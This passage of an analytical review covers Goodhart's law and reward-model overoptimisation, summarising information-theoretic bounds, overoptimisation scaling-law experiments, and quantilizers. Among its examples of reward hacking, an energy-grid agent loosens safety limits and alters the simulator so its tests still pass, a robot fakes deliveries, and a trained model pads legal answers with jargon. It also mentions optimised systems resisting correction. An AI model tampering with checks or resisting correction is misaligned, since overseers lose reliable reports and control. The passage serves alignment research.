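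In another reply, a commenter objected that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If U is always within ε of V, the option with the highest U has a V within 2ε of the best, since U can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. In the familiar failures, such as the bounty on cobras, the proxy was no longer even roughly right once people found the new strategy. One of the paper's authors accepted much of this. The paper's angle between two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas designers see mainly the ones that current policies visit often. Two rewards can agree closely on those and still have a large angle between them.

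The problem is worse when an agent gains new abilities, because the polytope changes. Suppose the delivery robot learns to leave a parcel at the depot and mark it as delivered, which is worth 5 on U and −10 on V in any weather. With three actions in each state, the polytope has four dimensions instead of two. At the corner with the highest U, the robot now fakes every delivery, which gives a U of 10 and a V of −20 per pair of trips. The angle between the two rewards rises from 83° to about 155°, so steepest ascent on U from the interior lowers V from the first step. A stopping rule that still uses the old bound loses its guarantee.

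## How much must a very capable optimiser be told to be safe?

If a stopping rule can fail once an agent gains new abilities, designers might instead try to describe what they want so well that the description holds whatever the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a minimum for how much information such a description must contain. Under the paper's assumptions, that minimum can be far more than anyone could supply.

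Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as everything a power company's sensors and customers report over a year. The environment fixes how likely each outcome is under each policy. The intended objective, V, gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy, U, gives it a score. Both depend only on the outcome and ignore how the agent brought it about, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by a consequentialist objective. (The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.)

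The designer first sends the agent a message about V. The message could be computer code, a written constitution or a set of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent builds U from this message, and nothing it later learns about the environment can change U. It then learns exactly how the environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected U.

One bit is the information needed to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the message is k bits long, U can carry at most k bits of information about V. Any minimum on the information U must carry about V is therefore also a minimum on the length of the message.

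### Two ways of knowing nothing

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. In the first, the agent knows nothing about the environment or about V. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The highest average V such an agent can achieve is V₀, which they think of as the designer's position before deploying any AI.

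In the second case, the agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of a network with random settings. A superintelligent robot would do everything it could to produce camera images that the network scores highly, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. Marklund and colleagues expect the average V to be close to zero, because most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people. An agent that deliberately minimised V would do even worse.

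The second agent is more dangerous because it is competent. Marklund and colleagues choose a safety threshold, t, between the two baselines and call an average V below t catastrophic. How bad a catastrophic outcome is therefore depends on t. If V₀ is 0.6 and t is 0.5, an average of 0.49 counts as a catastrophe.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a scale of severity that runs from the value of deploying no agent to the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In a small grid world, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the benefit. The paper also describes a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells. If each cell held a random block, the city would be gone, though the result would almost never be a city the player detests. The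 scale is useful because it distinguishes minor damage, such as a broken vase, from the loss of everything people have built.

### The lower bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be the real one. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let b be the average V from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average V is at least t, then

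bits of information about V in U ≥ D / a, where D = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and b, respectively. The theorem assumes that each outcome's V is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the range of results the agent can bring about gives no information about V.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a toy case. Each outcome has, say, a 1% chance of being safe (V = 1) and otherwise has V = 0. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, whether or not it is safe. A randomly chosen policy is much more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome, so an agent that acts at random does fairly well.

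This is equivalent to dealing all the outcomes at random into a million piles and then opening one pile. The agent takes the outcome with the highest U in the open pile. The designer must settle U before anyone knows which pile will open, so for an average V of 0.5, the top outcome must be safe in about half of all the piles. Without any information about V, it would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising the figure from 1% to 50% takes at least D bits per pile, and information about one pile is no help with another. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01 (the toy case does not need the extra half standard deviation),

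D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

For a million piles, the total is at least 2.33 million bits.

The designer could come fairly close to this minimum by listing safe outcomes and having U rank them above all others. A list of about 690,000 safe outcomes has an even chance of including an attainable one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying each takes about 8 bits, so the list needs about 5.6 million bits.

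### When does the bound become prohibitive?

The minimum of 2.33 million bits is demanding but achievable. It is about 290 kilobytes, or roughly a short novel in plain text. Developers train language models on far more text, but the bound counts only information about V. When a person chooses the better of two answers, the choice supplies at most one bit, however long the answers are, so reaching the minimum through choices alone would take at least 2.33 million of them. Ordinary writing also contains information about what people want, though it is hard to say how many bits.

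The table shows how the minimum changes when t stays at 0.5.

| b | D (bits) | a = 10⁻⁶ | a = 10⁻⁹ | a = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 18.9 | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the minimum by a thousand. Lowering b has much less effect. Between the last two rows, b falls by a factor of a million, but the minimum only doubles.

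Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its U depends on the number of outages and on the results of periodic simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. As with the broom, there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

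They suggest that specifying one outcome in this example might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable. Millions of terabytes would be prohibitive. But for the formula to require a terabyte per outcome, D would have to be about 8 trillion bits and b about 1/2^(16 trillion). If pursuing an arbitrary goal had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning out well, D would be under 20 bits.

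The bound can still be enormous if a is small enough. A year's record of a power grid includes the weather and every customer's request, so the chance that any particular record is attainable may be far below one in a trillion. The argument then depends on whether the designer has to deal with such records one at a time.

### When one lesson covers many outcomes

If values were independent, learning how bad a blackout is at 3:00 would tell the agent nothing about how bad one is at 3:01. This is plainly false, so Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. Outcomes now fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group share a single V and different groups have independent values. The formula is the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group, meaning the agent's best chance of achieving any outcome in it.

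Marklund and colleagues doubt that this makes the task manageable. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, so the bound does not shrink.

That conclusion depends heavily on the all-or-none assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome in a group independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A group of a thousand outcomes then has an attainability of about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2,330. For a group of a million outcomes, the attainability is 63% and the minimum is 3.7 bits.

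The reason outcomes are unattainable determines which assumption is closer to the truth. If a group requires a technology that cannot exist, every outcome in it is unattainable. But if one exact record is unattainable only because rain fell on a different day than the record specifies, some other record in the group "the power stays on" is almost always attainable. However, this group doesn't have a single V, because an agent could keep the power on by doing something terrible. A group with a single V has to specify everything people care about, which makes it narrower and harder to describe.

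Theorem 2 also assumes that nothing can be learned about one group from another, although people do this all the time and neural networks do it to some extent. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such lessons hold in cases unlike the training examples, and the theorem assumes that the lessons do not. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

Fixing U before the agent sees the environment also discards useful evidence. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a lot about what people want from the present state of the world, partly because people have spent a long time improving it. An objective such as "stay close to what would happen if you did nothing" uses this evidence and takes very few bits to state. Theorem 1 does not cover such an objective, because its scores depend on the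 environment. The objective would be a kind of impact penalty and would have the problems of offsetting and stasis, but a shortage of information does not cause those problems.

The theorems also assume an agent that knows the environment completely and maximises U exactly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* claims in its abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. But its conclusion acknowledges that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly maximise anything in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it did. Their results therefore describe what a perfect optimiser would do with these objectives, and today's systems may behave differently.

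### How accurate a test would have to be

Designers might hope to test U against V before deployment and reject any proxy that disagrees too often. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strict the test would have to be to exclude every "catastrophic" proxy, meaning one that drives V to its lowest possible level as optimisation becomes unlimited. In the paper's simplest model, V and U range from 0 to 1 over a finite number of states, and U passes if it differs from V in at most a fixed share of them.

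If no state has a V of exactly 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. V is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that matches V in the other three states but gives the crash a score of 1 is catastrophic, because the crash then scores highest. The same construction works in a world of a million states, where the proxy would agree with V in 99.9999% of them.

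The requirement is less strict if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must also underrate all of them. This version assumes that V takes at least three different values. If 10,000 of a million states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 10,001 states, so a test that allows disagreement in at most 1% of states would exclude it.

These results show that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. In a large world whose best state has a V of 0.9, mistakenly giving one random state a random score would still leave the best state on top about nine times in ten. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to every proxy with too little information, so it does not depend on an unlucky mistake, but it needs much stronger assumptions about how values are distributed across outcomes.

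### Doing better with a few bits

A proxy with too little information for a perfect optimiser can still be useful to a limited one. In Theorem 3, the agent starts with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or V. It can then make policies with a higher expected U more likely, subject to a KL penalty like the one in chatbot training. The parameter λ sets the weight of U relative to this penalty.

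However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above zero give an average V higher than V₀. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in V. Marklund and colleagues call this theorem Goldilocks' law.

The proof uses the proxy U = ηV + noise, where η is small and positive and the noise is random and independent of V. As λ increases from zero, average V at first rises at a rate of η times the average variance of V among the starting policies. Suppose there are two starting policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.01. With η = 0.1, average V initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ. Dividing η by ten divides the information U carries about V by roughly a hundred, but divides the initial gain by only ten.

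The guarantee applies to one well-behaved kind of proxy. If the errors in U systematically favoured bad policies, V could fall from the start. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gain or the λ at which it disappears. Marklund and colleagues describe the result as limiting capabilities, but λ controls how strongly the agent optimises, and the agent still knows the environment perfectly. The theorem therefore does not show that a less capable agent would be safe if it optimised U as strongly as it could.

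Limiting the agent also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues propose that it keep learning about people's preferences after deployment. The designer could correct it after watching it act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from the environment what people want. They prove no results about this proposal, but the toy case shows why it could help so much. If the designer can wait until a pile is open, only that pile matters, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, someone who can recognise a safe outcome would need to look at about a hundred proposals on average to find one. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive scheme, this works only if the agent waits for people. Those people must also be able to judge very complicated outcomes.

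### The case for a general limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and Maier argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They first reject the common assumption that a trained system satisfies the objective its developers trained it on. A network can represent only some behaviours, its training data are finite, and training rarely finds the best available settings, so the system departs from its formal objective. That objective also departs from what the developers want.

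A heavy-tailed error can make further optimisation useless or harmful. Developers cannot write V down as a formula, so Maier and Maier conclude that they cannot know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. They consider harm from continued optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They also expect strong optimisation to favour systems that acquire resources and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal, and they fear that people would eventually lose control. On this argument, developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the network can represent.

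The first step is a problem for Marklund and colleagues' theorems, which assume that the agent maximises U exactly. If training never produces such an agent, the theorems do not directly apply to trained systems. Maier and Maier would reply that imperfect training only adds more error, so the system may pursue something even further from V. That is possible, but a system that departs from its objective may also search less hard for the extremes where the objective fails.

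Their inference from an unknown tail to a harmful default is also weak. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make harm the likely outcome. Developers can also learn something about V without a formula, by asking people to judge a sample of results. These judgements can't locate the breaking point in advance, but they may reveal a decline in time to stop, if the decline is gradual and people can recognise it. A safety margin also requires this kind of evidence, because developers need some estimate of where V starts to fall to decide how early to stop.

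## What happens when optimisation against a proxy is increased step by step?

The direct way to find out where V starts to fall is to raise the optimisation strength in stages and measure V at each one. This is expensive with human judges, because the differences between stages are small and take many judgements to detect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

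Their large model, which they call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and its score counts as V. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and used each one as a proxy, U. They then optimised a language model against the proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

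Within each run, the proxy and the starting language model stayed the same and only the optimisation got stronger. Average V rose at first and then fell, while U kept rising.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation strength by the KL divergence from the original model, which has an exact formula for best-of-n if no two answers tie. Rank all the answers the model might write by proxy score, and let u be an answer's place in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so its probability density is 1. The best of n answers lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers,

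KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. (A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) Even n = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure V as the gain over the original model's average. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: V = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β ln d)

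The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. A larger α means larger gains, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner.

The best-of-n curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so V peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

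The table shows the best-of-n curve for a made-up proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With this proxy, drawing 1,000 answers instead of 148 would lose only about 5% of the gain, and selection would do no net harm until n reached 24 million. Best-of-n is hard to overdo because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so extra training can take a model well past the peak.

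Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. That was a real test of the formula, but neither the best-of-n formula nor the reinforcement-learning one has been derived, and neither can hold everywhere. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which they think is probably wrong. Both curves also fall without limit as d increases, but as n grows, best-of-n converges on the possible answer with the highest proxy score, which has a finite V.

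Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same V. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because it includes changes to the policy that affect neither U nor V, such as always opening with a different greeting. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve V at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

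Normally distributed errors that are independent of V could not have made V fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is the extremal mechanism, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation of the curves is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

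### Larger proxies, more data and larger language models

As the proxy got larger, β fell smoothly for both methods and V reached higher levels. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the whole improvement came from β. With α fixed and β lower, a larger proxy could be optimised further before V began to fall.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised V and reduced overoptimisation, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

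Gao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The larger model's answers were better to begin with, so optimisation improved them less. V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, although the larger one might have been expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The gap between U and V was also almost the same size, so in this experiment a more capable model did not make overoptimisation worse. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

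The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what developers might gain by replacing the proxy during training. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

Replacing the proxy therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. With ten stages instead of one, the peak is ten times as far out and ten times as high. This looks too optimistic, because it assumes that the tenth proxy leaves as much room for improvement as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they note that the formula must fail once the stages become too short.

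### Other methods of optimisation

Developers can also train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or related methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods overoptimise too. They measured V by how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model, preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset.

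Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the results do not favour either formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The failure therefore does not require a separate reward model for the language model to exploit.

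*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves for best-of-n: as n grows, V can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. With a larger n, the selected answer comes from higher in the proxy's ranking, so the curve depends on how V changes along that ranking.

Their theorem that no other shape is possible as long as V is bounded is too strong. Suppose V is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Average V is then 0.40 with no selection, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if V itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. Gans's example meets this condition, since V rises from the middling output to the good one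 and then drops at the hack. A developer who doesn't know whether the condition is met can't be sure that an observed rise or fall in average V will continue.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a proxy with a known fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy exact for most of them. Among the answers it ranked highest, they reversed the relationship, so that a higher U meant a lower V. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned rule that did not always take the top answer achieved a V about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A fault in so few answers matters because the highest-ranked of 50 answers comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

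They then trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, and used them to rank 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as selection became stronger. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to use the proxy to select answers at all.

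### Levelling off and getting worse

In all these experiments U eventually exceeded V, but this alone does not mean that V fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so stronger selection never lowers V.

Wahi reports a practical case in which a system found defects and explained its findings, and a second model judged the explanations. Revising the system's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because they now used vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the higher score did not show progress, but by this measure the system had not become worse at its task either.

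Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a reason to expect V to level off. In their model, V is normally distributed across possible answers with a standard deviation of σ, and the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another's. If a developer has M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the gain in V is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

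where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, K nats of optimisation can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Even someone who knew exactly how good those answers were could do no better than pick the best of them. With p = 1, this limits the gain to 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit.

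V need not fall after reaching this limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can come close to the limit by using a proxy that scores each answer by its expected V given the comparisons. Average U then equals average V for every policy that uses only these data, so V cannot fall while U rises. V can fall while U rises only if the proxy gets these expected values wrong, as a trained reward model may well do. The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse also scores each option by its expected value given the data.

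Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest V that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, while lines in √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). A developer who wants a higher peak must therefore collect many times more data for each further improvement. The fits do not show how fast V falls after the peak.

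In an experiment on legal questions, V seemed to level off while the system was getting much worse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on yes-or-no questions. The reward, U, was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. V was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model gave no answer in the required form. During training, U rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while V stayed close to zero.

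On 320 test questions, however, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Before training, the model answered 288 questions and got 160 right and 128 wrong, so V averaged 0.10. After training, it answered only 35, with 23 right and 12 wrong, so V averaged 0.03. The trained model was far less useful to somebody who needs an answer, but V fell only slightly because a missing answer scores halfway between a right and a wrong one, and the original model was not much better than guessing.

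The cause may simply be the length limit. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens, which is fewer words than that. The model learned to fill the available space, so the limit cut off the answer, which was supposed to come on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. A test with a higher limit would settle this. In either case, training pushed length to the limit, and the answer, which U did not measure, was lost as a result.

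### The comparison with overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have long seen a similar curve in overfitting, where a model trained on a fixed set of examples can keep improving on those examples while it gets worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues suggest treating this as a special case of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training examples as U and performance on new examples as part of V.

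As models get larger, overfitting can get worse and then better. Suppose we fit curves to ten data points. A curve with 4 adjustable parameters cannot pass through all the points, so it approximates them smoothly. A curve with 10 parameters has just enough to pass through all ten, but it may have to swing wildly between them. With 10,000 parameters, many different curves pass through the points, and a fitting method that favours simple curves can find a smooth one.

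In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each gain in U uses up a resource that V also needs, so an optimiser does more damage as it gets better at raising U. Extra parameters take nothing away from a fitted curve, so the curve's eventual improvement doesn't imply that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would also get past the stage where it does damage.

*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the same pattern, in which training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. It treats overoptimisation as a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting, which is a failure of generalisation, but does not correct a faulty measure.

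A proxy can be wrong because it has learned the labels imperfectly or because the labels themselves are wrong. Gao's experiment contains only the first problem, since the gold model defines V and labels every comparison, which makes the labels correct by definition. More comparisons should therefore help, and they did. If human judges are impressed by long and confident answers, more of their judgements will teach the proxy this preference more accurately rather than correct it.

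As an example of faulty measurement, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

### When a model stands in for people

Gao's experiment shows that a learned proxy can diverge from the judge it was trained to imitate when only the optimisation strength changes. It gives much less guidance on how much optimisation is safe when the judges are human, because it leaves out the difference between what judges approve and what people want.

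One of the paper's examples shows that the gold model can score a wrong answer above a right one. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n returned the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it returned a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34, which is the expected pattern. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which is also wrong, but the gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, so this example does not invalidate the curves.

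The proxies may also share some of the gold model's mistakes, since they have the same architecture and were trained on its labels. When optimisation exploits a shared mistake, U and the gold score both rise even though a person would see no improvement. V as judged by people may therefore peak earlier than the fitted curves suggest.

Human judges are also less consistent than a gold model. Khalaf and colleagues imitated this by training some proxies on data with 25% label noise, and still found the rise and fall in some of them. Aouad and colleagues used random labels that differed from the gold model's preference in about a third of the comparisons, and their formula still fitted well. But unlike random errors, a preference that most judges share does not cancel out as the data grow. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so their results have a similar weakness. Sahoo and Shenk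 needed no judge because they could check answers against a key, but this is possible only for questions whose answers somebody already knows.

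## Does optimising less hard help?

Designers who cannot write a safe objective can keep the proxy and optimise it less hard. For example, they can stop training early, or start from behaviour that people already trust and limit how far the system may depart from it.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted baseline

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposed a system called a quantilizer. As MIRI explained in its 2015 announcement of her paper, a quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected U and draws one at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1, it copies the baseline. As q approaches zero, it tends towards picking the highest-scoring action in the baseline.

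Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action in the top fraction therefore gets Q(a) = D(a)/q, and no action gets more than that. If the harm c(a) of an action is never negative,

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a) = (baseline's expected harm) / q.

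Suppose people doing a task cause a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, and each disaster has a harm of 1. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit only if every disaster is in the top 1% of actions ranked by U, in which case disasters make up a tenth of that top 1%. If U is unrelated to disasters, the quantilizer causes them as often as people do.

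The limit holds however badly U ranks the actions, because the derivation assumes nothing about that ranking. No other method can give a stronger guarantee from the same information. If a strategy makes an action 100 times as likely as the baseline does, all of the unknown harm might come from that action, and expected harm would then be 100 times the baseline's. The guarantee therefore depends on the largest such ratio, and for any given ratio the quantilizer achieves the highest average U. The forum post *explained simply quantilizers* presents this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work and describes best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. Best-of-100 also makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the baseline does. If U is normally distributed, best-of-100 raises it by 2.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.7 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

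In Gans's example with three outputs, the hack makes up 2% of the baseline and the good output 49%. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 draws only from these two, and average quality is 0.88, slightly better than best-of-n ever achieves. With q = 0.1, it picks the hack a fifth of the time and average quality is 0.80. Below about q = 0.06 it does worse than no selection, and at q = 0.02 it produces only the hack. A designer who doesn't know how common the hack is can't tell which of these values of q is safe.

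### When the guarantee weakens

The safety of this method depends on the baseline. To be 95% confident that people cause a disaster less than once in 1,000 attempts, a designer would need to see about 3,000 attempts without one. Even then, with q = 0.01, the chance of disaster could be as high as 10%. To bring that limit down to one in 1,000, the designer would need to see about 300,000 disaster-free attempts. A program that has learned to imitate people may also misjudge how often they take very rare actions, which matter most here.

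The derivation also assumed that U may overrate actions but never underrates them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. Suppose U overrates half of the baseline's actions by 1,000 and underrates the other half by 1,000. The baseline looks safe because the errors cancel out. But if U ranks the overrated half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and falls 1,000 short of U's estimate. Carey proved that if errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying the baseline has any guarantee. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the baseline or maximising U, not from anything in between.

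Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In a pinball game, a program trained on the score traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. A hopping robot trained on how far it leans forward leans until it falls over. A car trained to be as far right as possible stays on a hill instead of going to the finish. The quantilizers achieved a higher V than these programs in all three tasks. However, only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping task clearly beat imitation of the human players. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car task and in pinball, which was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem.

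A quantilizer that makes many separate choices can lose its guarantee altogether. Suppose a trader makes a certain risky trade on one day in ten, independently of the other days, and the market crashes if the trade happens ten days running. Over ten days, the trader has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of causing a crash. If the risky trade has the highest U, a quantilizer based on this trader that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.1 makes the trade every day, and the crash is certain. Each day's choice stays within the limit of making the trade at most ten times as likely, but over ten days these factors multiply to 10¹⁰.

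The quantilizer could instead choose a complete ten-day plan with q = 0.1, which would limit the probability of a crash to at most 10⁻⁹, but it would then optimise much less strongly. If it spread the permitted factor of ten evenly over the ten days, it could make each day's best trades only about 1.26 times as likely as the human trader does. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and shows that computing the policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. It assumes that the harms are independent, which is false of the crash, because the combination of trades causes it.

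### Penalising what the baseline rarely does

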